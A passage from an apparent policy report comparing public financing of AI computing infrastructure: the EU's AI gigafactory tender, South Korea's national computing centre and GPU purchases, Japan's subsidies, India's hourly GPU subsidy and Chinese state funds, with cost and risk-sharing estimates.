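| Building, land and power connection | €0.7bn | €1.1bn | €1.8bn |
| EU purchases | €200m | €480m | €680m |
| State purchases | €200m | €480m | €680m |
| Public payments per year, for five years | €80m | €192m | €272m |
| Money the consortium must raise before payments start | €2.3bn | €3.5bn | €5.8bn |

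The table assumes that the 17 percent limit applies to the whole project. If EuroHPC JU applied it to the equipment in each phase separately, the EU's total would fall to €608 million. In Lot 1, the €500 million ceiling would apply instead, so public money would cover 25 percent of the same €4 billion.

If the parties signed in March 2027 and the site took the full 18 months to build, the first public money would arrive around the end of 2028. The consortium must therefore raise the whole cost of phase 1 from its owners and lenders. The public contract would help it borrow. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, the €1.36 billion of payments over both phases would be worth about €1.1 billion when they started. Lenders could safely advance at most roughly that much against the contract, and less in practice, because some of the payments must cover running costs. The other €4.7 billion would depend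 on other customers and the owners' money.

Epoch AI's cost model implies that a site with this much equipment costs about €1.3 billion a year to own and run. The public payments of €272 million would buy about a fifth of the site's computing time if the consortium sold it at cost, and less if it sold at a profit. The consortium would have to earn at least another €1 billion a year elsewhere to break even.

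If the site never opens, its owners and lenders lose their money and the EU and the states pay nothing. If it opens but cannot find enough other customers, the owners and lenders again lose first. The public authorities can stop paying if the site shuts down, but they would then have to find computing time elsewhere. Private lenders therefore still have a strong reason to check demand, and a full loan guarantee would remove that reason.

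The public authorities take on the risk that computing becomes cheaper. Bidders must offer prices for the entire contract, and new chips could make a price agreed in early 2027 look expensive by 2032. For example, if the market price fell by 20 percent a year, computing time bought for €400 million over five years would have cost only about €270 million on the market. The tender gives some protection for phase 2 by barring increases in the price per unit of performance, but it does not require the price to fall with the market.

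### Firm and conditional money

The EU describes the gigafactories as a €30 billion plan, in which about €10 billion would come from public sources and €20 billion from private ones, but only a small part of this money is certain.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | Up to €1bn | Committed to phase 1 |
| States' share of phase 1 | At least €1bn | Firm only once each state confirms it |
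| EU budget after 2027 | About €4bn | Depends on the next long-term budget |
| States' share of phase 2 | At least €4bn | Indicative |
| Private investors | Over €20bn | Expected |

The EU plans its spending in seven-year budgets, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the next one, which runs from 2028 to 2034. EuroHPC JU acknowledged in its tender announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), that most of the funds would come from this budget. The €4 billion also depends on a separate financing decision, a successor to EuroHPC JU, and money in each annual budget.

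Without phase 2, the sites would not be gigafactories by the EU's definition. A medium site would stop at about the size of JUPITER, and a large one at about 1.7 times JUPITER's size. A consortium could still expand with private money, but it would have to find customers for the extra computing without the EU's help.

The €20 billion figure has also changed meaning. In February 2025 it was the size of a new European fund, but in the 2026 plan it is the amount private investors are expected to add. Open Future (2026), a European think tank, found that figures for AI investment often mix actual spending with future commitments and political pledges. Headlines about a €30 billion gigafactory programme, for example, include €20 billion that no investor has yet promised.

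### Delays and bidders

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU first moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That article appeared three weeks before the original deadline, and bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment, so the absence of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest.

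On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027, to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). It also told bidders that, for technical reasons, they had to resubmit anything they had already submitted. Lot 2 kept its December deadline at first, but at the end of November the news agency Europa Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that EuroHPC JU had extended that deadline to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)).

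The reason for Lot 1 is more worrying. A state that cannot promise its share can hold up a site altogether, because the EU pays only if states match its money, whereas a company that needs a few more weeks may still submit a strong bid. Eighteen member states had joined the purchase, according to Europa Press. EuroHPC JU planned in June to make their promises binding six weeks before the deadline.

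The extensions also make the schedule tight. The Commission wanted the sites working by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC JU's June timetable allows about two months between the deadline and the contracts. On that basis, the winners of Lot 1 would sign around April 2027 and, if they needed the full 18 months, open their sites in October 2028. Full-size sites would probably follow in 2029 or later.

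On 16 November Nokia, the network company Telia, the AI cloud firms Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton announced that they would bid together for an EU AI gigafactory as AI Gigafactory Northern. They plan linked sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and a fourth in Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The tender allows linked sites, but at least one must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own. That rule matters for training because Oulu and Valmiera are more than 800 kilometres apart, and a large run would be much easier to keep at a single site.

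Spain is preparing a bid for Lot 2. Its consortium consists of the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Spain is also one of the 18 states that will buy computing time, so its government would be both a seller and a customer. EuroHPC JU has tried to limit such conflicts by excluding the states from the evaluation of bids.

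Some earlier proposals looked less solid. Lockwood, who follows the supercomputing industry, noted that Romania's Black Sea consortium did not appear to have a clear industrial leader. EuroHPC JU's conditions should exclude the weakest groups, though the requirements it described in June were low. A consortium's members must together average more than €200 million a year in sales and have experience of building and running an AI site of at least 5 MW, a thirtieth of the power a full-size large gigafactory needs.

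### Whether the sites could train frontier models

EuroHPC JU says gigafactories will make "large-scale frontier AI training" possible. The regulation also describes them as necessary for the next generation of frontier models. Their minimum sizes do not support this claim.

| | IT power | Compared with New Carlisle in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 120 MW | 12% |
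| Large gigafactory, full size | 150 MW | 14% |
| All seven gigafactories | 930 MW | 90% |
| Microsoft's Fairwater in 2028 | 2,263 MW | 218% |

Under the assumptions that Berg and Ho used for a US national project, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 7×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is about 1.7 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest known training run as of mid-2025. A large gigafactory of the minimum size could thus train a frontier model of early 2025, but probably not before 2029. If the largest single site has kept growing on trend, it could already perform about 16 times as much computation in 100 days as such a gigafactory.

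A consortium can build more than the minimum, and the tender gives extra points for size. At the prices Berg and Ho assumed, the €4 billion of equipment in the example would buy about 230,000 H100-equivalents in 2028. That would be a large cluster for a European developer, but it would have only about a seventh of the computing power of the largest site in late 2026.

These comparisons also assume that one developer gets the whole site. In the example, public users get at most about a fifth of the time, and 40 percent of their initial share goes to finished services, which leaves about 12 percent of the site for public users who want to develop models. The consortium must provide their time in one block for exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, but only on a "best-efforts" basis. To train on the whole site, a European developer would have to buy most of the time commercially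 or persuade the consortium to move its other customers.

The regulation offers one route to large models by allowing the EU to give its computing time free to European projects that develop open frontier models. These projects are selected through a competition, and member states can add some of their own computing time. If the EU used several sites this way, it could support a few substantial projects, but each would still be far smaller than the largest commercial training runs.

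The way the EU divides the budget is a bigger obstacle to reaching the frontier than the budget's size. At $1.17 to the euro, the full €30 billion would be about $35 billion, enough for roughly 0.9 IT-GW at Epoch AI's price. A single site of that size would have close to New Carlisle's present capacity. The EU plans to spread the money over at least seven member states. This makes it easier to persuade national governments to contribute and gives more universities and companies a site nearby, but it also makes it unlikely that any single gigafactory will reach the frontier. The €10 billion of public money alone would pay for about 0.3 IT-GW, and the €1 billion that the EU has committed would pay for about 30 MW.

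The seven sites could still greatly improve general access to AI computing for European users. Stan reports that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

### Demand, American companies and American chips

A gigafactory needs customers for the four-fifths or more of its capacity that the public sector does not buy. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that European demand may not be enough at first. The think tank also objects that the EU assumes European AI will need very large sites. If companies mostly use small specialised models, or rent large ones from American providers, the gigafactories could go partly unused.

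To reduce this risk, the tender calls for evidence of demand, such as letters of intent and signed contracts. Bidders must also explain how they would cope with relying on a few large customers. Virkkunen defends the sites as a "strategic necessity for Europe", according to Verdict. That may justify paying for some capacity before the demand exists, but it leaves investors, who have to supply most of the money, without an answer about who will rent the rest.

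The most likely large customers for a gigafactory are the big US cloud companies. EuroHPC JU allows them to become anchor customers and expects that they could help a site open quickly and cover its costs. Open Future points to a Commission study which found that owners of new European data centres often lease them to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return. A gigafactory might therefore depend on rent from these companies, even though it is meant to make Europe less dependent on them.

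The Commission treats control of the site separately from the use of its computers. A company controlled from within the EU must lead each consortium, and qualified staff in the EU must run the essential systems. A public body made up of the Commission and contributing states must approve any change of ownership that affects public interests. Each consortium also needs a plan, with dates, for finding more European customers.

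These rules protect the building and its core systems better than they serve the original aim. An American anchor customer can run services on its part of the site without meeting all the EU's conditions on control. The consortium must still screen the final users there. That could keep out a hostile user, but it would not make a European company that rents computing time from Amazon less dependent on Amazon.

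Chips present a similar difficulty because, as Stan notes, they will come from the United States. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain them, Europa Press reports. Under the terms presented in June, consortia that use American chips must follow any US restrictions on their use. The US government could therefore limit what a site does even if all its owners and managers were European.

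EuroHPC JU encourages consortia to introduce European chips in phase 2, but only if they are mature and competitive enough. It is firmer about software, expecting each site to have a working set of European-controlled cloud and AI programs within four years of opening. This order is realistic because European companies can adapt open-source software much sooner than they can match Nvidia's processors. But by the end of those four years, most of the five-year public purchase for phase 1 will be over, and the first chips will be close to needing replacement.

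## Public compute programmes in South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea, Japan and India spend public money on AI chips for domestic users. South Korea buys chips and owns shares in a new data centre. Japan pays part of cloud companies' equipment costs, and India pays part of the rent for chips hired by approved users. All three have also given selected developers enough chips to train national models, but none has paid for anything close to a frontier training cluster.

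### Two Korean tenders without a bidder

In January 2025 the South Korean government published a plan for a National AI Computing Center outside the Seoul region, which would serve researchers, start-ups and other companies. The budget was up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.9 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026). A new company with state and private shareholders would build and run the centre.

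Kakao, Naver and the three mobile carriers attended the briefing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*, but nobody had applied when the call closed in May. The Ministry of Science and ICT reopened the call on 2 June on the same terms, and eleven days later it again had no applicants.

The state was to own 51 percent of the company and private partners 49 percent. Each side would put in up to 200 billion won over six years, and the company would borrow the rest from state and commercial banks. Managers would come mainly from the private side, but the government could outvote them. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* also reports a fear that the government would designate the company a public institution, which in South Korea brings state supervision of budgets and staffing.

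Companies objected most to a buy-back clause, or put option, which required the private partners to buy the state's shares, with interest, if the company closed. If each side had invested 200 billion won, the shares became worthless after five years and the interest was 4 percent, the private partners would lose their own 200 billion won and owe the state another 243 billion. The state would lose nothing on its shares. The clause would have made private companies protect the government, the reverse of the arrangement OpenAI's Sarah Friar had described, in which the government protects private lenders.

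The ministry also wanted Korean-designed chips to make up as much as half of the centre's processors by 2030, although few customers had used them. The first call closed days before a presidential election, so some companies preferred to wait for the new government. Baek Eun-kyung, a professor at Ewha Womans University, pointed to South Korea's shortage of specialists in running large computing systems, a problem that better terms could not solve.

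### The terms that attracted Samsung SDS

The ministry tried again on 8 September 2025 with very different terms, which The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* sets out. A consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, made the only bid.

| | First two tenders, 2025 | Third tender, 2025 | Agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
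| State's share of the company | 51% | Under 30% | 29% |
| State's equity | Up to 200bn won | 80bn won, plus investment by state banks | 116bn won |
| Buy-back clause | Yes | No | No |
| Korean-designed chips | Up to half by 2030 | No quota | Test area, then commercial use |
| Planned opening | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |

Two state banks, the Korea Development Bank and the Industrial Bank of Korea, would take preferred shares. Holders of preferred shares normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders, so the state would have some protection without requiring its partners to repay it.

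The government also offered up to 2.5 trillion won in loans through the Korea Development Bank and raised the tax credit for such investments from 1–10 percent to 15–25 percent. If all 2.5 trillion won qualified and the company owed enough tax to claim the full credit, the credit would be worth 375–625 billion won, or three to five times the state's equity.

It is hard to tell how much the new terms mattered, because the market had also changed. At the groundbreaking, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon recalled that companies had expected low profits from AI data centres when the project began and said the mood had completely reversed, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. With only one bidder, the ministry also could not compare offers to judge whether it had conceded too much.

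DigitalToday reported that the state banks reviewed the consortium's finances and that the ministry named the consortium the preferred negotiating partner in March 2026. The partners founded the Korea AI Computing Center company (KOACC) on 10 June, according to *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (안, 2026). Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder, and the consortium also includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the regional government. Because the regional government is a member, some of the money on the private side may also be public.

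Construction of the two-storey centre began on 3 August 2026 at Haenam, in the far south-west. It will have a 40 MW power supply and is due to house 15,000 AI chips. KOACC plans to offer some computing from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027 and to open the new centre at the end of 2028.

Ministry officials told reporters that the 15,000 chips were a target. The consortium based its bid on Nvidia's B200 but will choose the newest suitable chip when it buys, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). This is sensible because a B200 would be several years old by the opening.

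### Who would pay if the Korean centre failed

KOACC's shareholders are investing 400 billion won, of which 284 billion comes from the consortium, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. That leaves KOACC to raise about 2.1 trillion won, or 84 percent of the budget, elsewhere. The U.S. Energy Department's loan programme would cover at most 80 percent of a project's budget.

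Who lends to KOACC matters more than who owns its shares. Suppose it borrowed the whole 2.1 trillion won and failed before repaying any, and its assets sold for half their cost.

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Consortium's shares | 284bn won |
| State's shares | 116bn won |
| Lenders | 850bn won |

If state banks made all the loans, the public would bear 77 percent of the loss while owning 29 percent of the company. If commercial banks made them without a guarantee, the public would bear 9 percent. The partners have announced the total but not how they will divide the borrowing.

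Much depends on whether KOACC finds customers. In the third tender, the ministry promised to give the centre priority in government AI projects. By August 2026, however, officials were still considering how to do so, and KOACC and its partners had not agreed how much of the computing would go to public users. Such a promise gives lenders much less assurance than a signed contract like the EU's advance purchase.

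### Chips the Korean state buys

Without waiting for the new centre, the South Korean government set aside 1.46 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, to obtain 10,000 advanced GPUs before the end of 2025 (*‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치*, 2025). It planned to place the chips with cloud companies, which already had buildings and staff. NVIDIA (2025) later announced that more than 50,000 of its GPUs would go to the new centre and to NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud.

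On 26 November 2026 the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which distributes the chips, said it would have 16,832 GPUs for government use in 2027. Together they equal 23,688 B200s in performance, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026). The newest are Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which NIPA plans to start offering in March. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reported that these had already reached South Korea.

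If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, as earlier, the whole stock equals about 59,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of the estimated computing power of the largest private site. The Korean chips are also spread across several sites and serve many users.

In a trial in the autumn of 2026, NIPA lent 480 of Nvidia's B300 chips to small companies, universities and research institutes for 43 days, free of charge, with only 8 to 32 chips for each project, according to 최 (2026), in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진*. That is plenty for adapting an existing model.

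Some users leave much of their GPU capacity unused. In a separate scheme, the South Korean government rents GPUs from cloud companies, and 350 of the 478 GPUs ran below 50 percent utilisation in 2026. The share was almost the same the year before, according to 남 and 한 (2026), in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백*. The ministry replied that use varies with the stage of a project, but it did not explain how it calculated the rate. The scheme is tiny compared with the government's own stock of GPUs, so the figures may not apply to that stock.

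A lack of skilled staff could be part of the cause. In a 2023 survey of Korean AI companies, 82 percent reported a shortage of staff, and they rated it a more serious problem than a shortage of computing power. From 2027 NIPA will check whether applicants have the data and staff they need. It can also take chips back from users who stay below 20 percent for two months in a row.

The ministry's budget for AI computing is 2.08 trillion won in 2026, and the South Korean government has proposed 3.85 trillion won (about $2.9 billion) for 2027. Some of the 2027 money will pay for rented chips. If all of it went to new capacity, it would buy about 76 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's price per megawatt, or 7 percent of the New Carlisle data centre's.

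### The Korean model competition

South Korea also wants language models that do not depend on foreign developers. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to compete in a contest with periodic eliminations. The April 2025 plan had set aside 157.6 billion won, about $118 million, to rent 2,000 GPUs for the project.

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then offered a place to a new team, but Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry thought a second public failure would hurt a large company more than the free chips would help it. Eliminating teams lets the ministry concentrate its chips on fewer of them, but it can drive away the most experienced companies.

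The largest model from the first round was SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). SK Telecom was also renting chips to the government for the project, but it trained A.X K1 on its own chips, so LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, is a better measure of what the public chips made possible.

Even if all 2,000 of those chips had been B200s and one team had used them for 100 days, they could have performed only about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP under Berg and Ho's assumptions. Training Grok 3, a frontier model from early 2025, took about 11 times as much.

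### The National Growth Fund

The state's equity in KOACC needed approval from the National Growth Fund, which the government set up in December 2025 to invest in strategic industries. The fund plans to provide 150 trillion won (about $112 billion) over five years, half from private investors and half from government-guaranteed bonds.

The whole fund could pay for about 3 GW of IT capacity at the price Epoch AI gives, but it must also support semiconductors, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. In AI, it has chosen to invest in the model developer Upstage and the chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI (유, 2026, *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅*). The state therefore holds shares in Upstage, whose models it also judges in the competition.

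South Korea's National Growth Fund financed AI chips and data centres on a large scale in May 2026. In June it approved another 370 billion won for a wind farm, a factory for undersea power cables and a maker of memory-chip parts, according to *국민성장펀드, AI 전력망에 3700억 투입…에너지 인프라로 지원축 확장* (류, 2026). The cable factory and the parts maker can sell to many customers, so they are safer investments than a GPU data centre.

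A private project led by Brookfield, the investment firm behind the Paducah campus, will spend 12.6 trillion won ($9.45 billion) on computing equipment for Naver Cloud. KB Kookmin Bank is arranging 10.7 trillion won of loans, according to *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (Park, 2026). The project is five times the size of the national centre at Haenam and borrows almost the same share of its cost. The main difference is that it already has a large customer. A firm contract for computing time might therefore have helped KOACC more than extra state equity.

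### Japan's subsidies for cloud companies

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays cloud companies up to half the cost of their AI equipment, which the companies own. It does this under a 2022 economic security law that lets it subsidise supplies critical to the country. In April 2024 it promised up to ¥72.5 billion, about $470 million, to five companies. Sakura Internet was to get ¥50.1 billion and the telecoms company KDDI ¥10.2 billion, with the rest going to Highreso, Rutilea and GMO Internet. The following month METI promised SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion.

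If METI paid half the cost in every case, these subsidies would support about ¥229 billion ($1.5 billion) of investment. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy the six companies a total of about 39 MW of IT power.

The company has to raise the other half of the money and find customers. If it fails to sell its computing time, it loses its own investment, and by then taxpayers have usually paid their share. Sakura's subsidy, for example, was more than twice its annual sales at the time, and in 2025 the company had to cut its profit forecast after it sold less GPU time than expected.

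SoftBank had installed more than 10,000 GPUs by July 2025, including over 4,000 Blackwells, but in stages rather than as one cluster. ABCI 3.0, which a national research institute opened in January 2025, is one of the largest single public machines, with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips.

### GENIAC and Japan's trillion-parameter plan

METI began a second programme, GENIAC, in February 2024. It helps developers pay for cloud computing time to train their models, so they don't need to own chips. The first round supported ten developers for about six months each. The third, in 2025, supported 24 projects, many building specialised models for fields such as medicine or manufacturing.

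The largest model that a GENIAC project trained from scratch appears to have 172 billion parameters. A group led by the National Institute of Informatics released it in late 2024. Rakuten later used the programme to develop a model with about 700 billion parameters, but based it on an existing open model, which takes far less computing than training from scratch.

In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) over five years on a domestic model with around a trillion parameters. SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks were to take part through a new company. METI's budget for the fiscal year that began in April 2026 included ¥387.3 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots.

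If the full ¥1 trillion were spent on equipment, it would buy about 170 MW of IT power, a sixth of the amount at New Carlisle. The ¥1 trillion would be by far the largest sum in Japan for one model, though only a fifth of the $33.3 billion that Japan has agreed to finance for gas plants in Ohio. A trillion parameters alone would not make it a frontier model, because a model's abilities depend as much on the amount and quality of its training.

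### India's hourly subsidy

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years, of which about ₹45.6 billion, or $0.5 billion, was for computing. The government first considered building its own facility but chose to rent GPUs from private companies, which compete on price to join an approved list. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for GPU time, and the mission pays up to 40 percent of the bill.

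India's original target was 10,000 GPUs. By early 2026 the government counted more than 38,000, offered at an average subsidised price of ₹65 (about 75 US cents) an hour. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised another 20,000.

The suppliers own these GPUs, and the count covers all they have offered, whether or not users have hired them. The computing budget would not cover five years of constant use. If ₹65 is 60 percent of the full hourly price, the state pays about ₹43 per GPU-hour. Running 38,000 GPUs day and night would then cost the state about ₹14 billion a year and use up the budget in a little over three years.

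The IndiaAI Mission makes much larger allocations for national models. In April 2025 it selected the Bangalore start-up Sarvam AI and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch and focused on Indian languages. Those 4,096 H100s could perform about 2.9×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fourteenth of the compute used to train Grok 3, and would need only about 6 MW of power.

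### Sharing the risk or paying for use

| | South Korea | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | $2.9bn proposed for 2027 | $2.5bn for fiscal 2026, including data and robotics | $0.5bn for computing over five years |
| IT power it would buy | 76 MW | 66 MW | 13 MW |
| Large single machine or allocation | About 8,500 GPUs in the Hangang supercomputer; 15,000 planned at Haenam | 6,128 GPUs in ABCI 3.0 | 4,096 GPUs for Sarvam |
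| Largest model trained from scratch with public chips or funds | 236bn parameters | 172bn parameters | 105bn parameters |

Hangang, South Korea's sixth national supercomputer, began running in early November 2026 and ranked 12th on the Top500 list, according to Edaily's *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 세계 순위 12위 기록* (2026). Like Lux at Oak Ridge, it serves many scientific projects. The Haenam centre will overtake it in 2028, but Haenam's roughly 30 MW of IT power will be about 3 percent of New Carlisle's present capacity. If its 15,000 chips were B200s, they would have 2 percent of the computing power of today's largest site. That share would fall to about 0.2 percent by the end of 2028 if the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months.

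The programmes differ most in who bears the loss when demand falls short. Suppose a supplier installs $100 million of chips and customers want only half. If the Korean state has bought the chips, taxpayers bear the $50 million cost of the idle half. Under Japan's equipment subsidy, taxpayers and the cloud company bear $25 million each. In India, the supplier bears the full $50 million because the mission pays only for hours used. At Haenam, KOACC's shareholders would bear the first losses, followed by its lenders, who may be state banks.

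Paying for use has also worked fastest. India had nearly four times its target number of chips within two years, partly because suppliers could offer chips they already owned or had ordered. The chips South Korea bought directly reached users in 2026, while its jointly owned centre will open almost four years after the government announced it. Japan's equipment subsidies took about a year to bring large numbers of chips into operation.

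An Indian supplier cannot be sure that anyone will rent its chips next year, so banks will lend little against the subsidy. This matters less for a few thousand GPUs than for a site costing billions of dollars. A government that wanted to use this kind of subsidy to get a single large cluster built would also have to buy computing time in advance, as the EU plans to.

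## State finance for AI computing in China

China's central and local governments support AI computing through investment funds, state banks, subsidies and state-owned companies. American advocates of a national AI project often cite this support. Nobody has published a reliable total for it, and it has not yet produced a site close in size to the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

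### Western computing hubs

In February 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan that steers new data centres to western regions where power is cheap, so that users in the crowded east can rent them over long-distance networks. The computing network now has eight national hubs and ten clusters, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Regional governments help with land, clean power, infrastructure subsidies, quick approvals and tax breaks (Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*).

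Companies pay for most of the construction. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* puts public investment in the plan at $6.1 billion by August 2024, out of about $28 billion in total, but it is a data-centre contractor's blog post and so only a rough guide. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises (Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026)). At Epoch AI's price, that would buy about 15.5 IT-GW over five years, compared with about 19 IT-GW for the four largest US cloud companies' 2026 budgets alone.

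Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres, most of them run by state telecom companies. But officials had already given that number in January 2025 as a projection of total investment, according to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), so it should not be read as a government budget.

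### Funds, banks, vouchers and cheap power

The state has put its largest AI investments into chipmaking. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. It received another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, bringing the total to nearly $100 billion (Wang, *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*). The fund buys shares in companies such as SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips.

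Two newer funds invest in young companies. The government set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025 and a 100 billion yuan venture fund, with three regional branches, less than a year later. If the whole AI fund went into one cluster, it would buy about 0.2 IT-GW. Provinces and cities also have funds. By the end of 2024, all such government funds, across every industry, had 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments, but Wang notes that this total includes money the funds have not received.

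These funds also give the state stakes in companies that train models. WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, none of which appears on its share register. DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

State banks lend to the same industries, but their figures rarely separate computing from other technology. At the end of 2024, small and medium-sized technology companies owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan, 21 percent more than a year earlier (China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*). In January 2025 the state-controlled Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to the whole AI industry, from chips to robots.

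Cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for computing time. Shenzhen said in December 2024 that it would issue up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) of vouchers a year. They cover up to half of a company's bill for training models, or up to 60 percent for a start-up. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers in July 2025. If Shenzhen's vouchers covered half of every bill, they would support about $140 million of computing a year, enough to own and run roughly 16 MW of computing capacity. Vouchers can help a small developer a great deal, but they would cover very little of the cost of a frontier cluster.

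Some provinces pay up to half of a data centre's power bill, and state-backed centres must use Chinese chips (Sinolytics). Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have reserved their largest discounts for sites with Chinese chips, which generally need more electricity for the same work.

The state also builds computing capacity through its telecom companies. China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, and it is building gigawatt-scale parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). In February 2026, the head of the agency that supervises central state-owned companies told those companies to be key providers of AI computing (Ren, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, 2026).

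| Channel | Example | Who loses if demand is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Western hubs | 4tn yuan expected in 2026–30, mainly from companies | Companies and lenders; local governments lose what they spent on subsidies |
| Investment funds | 344bn yuan for the Big Fund in 2024 | The state as shareholder, with other investors |
| State bank loans | 1tn yuan from Bank of China over five years | Owners first, then the bank |
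| Vouchers | Up to 500m yuan a year in Shenzhen | The data centre's owner, since vouchers pay only for use |
| Power discounts | Up to half the bill | The data centre's owner |
| State telecom companies | 37.3bn yuan at China Mobile in 2025 | The companies, and so mainly the state |

The funds can sometimes pass their losses on to companies and founders. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a clause requiring the company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target. About two-thirds of these clauses also make the founder personally liable. South Korea's government asked for a similar protection in its first two tenders and got no bidders.

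### How much of the spending is public

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of three or more. Bank of America forecast that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan in AI that year (Fintech News Hong Kong), with up to 400 billion coming from the government (Tech Wire Asia). The public share would be at most 57–67 percent, depending on the total. It is unclear whether the bank counted the state telecom companies as part of the government.

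Researchers led by Zhang Yu at Renmin University added up company plans and expected the technology giants and the three state telecom companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, China Banking News reports. If Bank of America's total was right, everyone else would invest 110–210 billion yuan, or 18–30 percent of the total. That range probably understates the public share, because it counts the state telecom companies as private.

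In government procurement documents for computing centres, Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure (Malay Mail (2025)). That is about a sixteenth of Bank of America's upper estimate for 2025. It is best treated as a minimum, because such documents do not cover bank loans, fund investments and much of what the telecom companies build for themselves.

The rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to invest $140–165 billion in 2026, up from about $65 billion in 2025 (Caixin Global (2026)). If the state supplied all 2 trillion yuan of the draft plan in equal amounts over five years, it would add about $59 billion a year, or 26–30 percent of the combined total. This overstates the state's share if private companies are to supply some of the 2 trillion yuan, but the companies' budgets also include non-AI spending, which makes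 the state's share look smaller.

A similar check for 2025 gives a higher public share. Even if the government spent the full 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) that Bank of America estimated, that would be 46 percent of combined spending by the government and the leading technology companies. The public share therefore seems more likely to be between a quarter and a half than two-thirds, but nobody has the data to be confident.

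Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Chinese technology companies may invest less because they can use state-backed data centres. Even combined, Chinese state and company spending would be under $225 billion in 2026, compared with more than $785 billion for the six largest US cloud companies.

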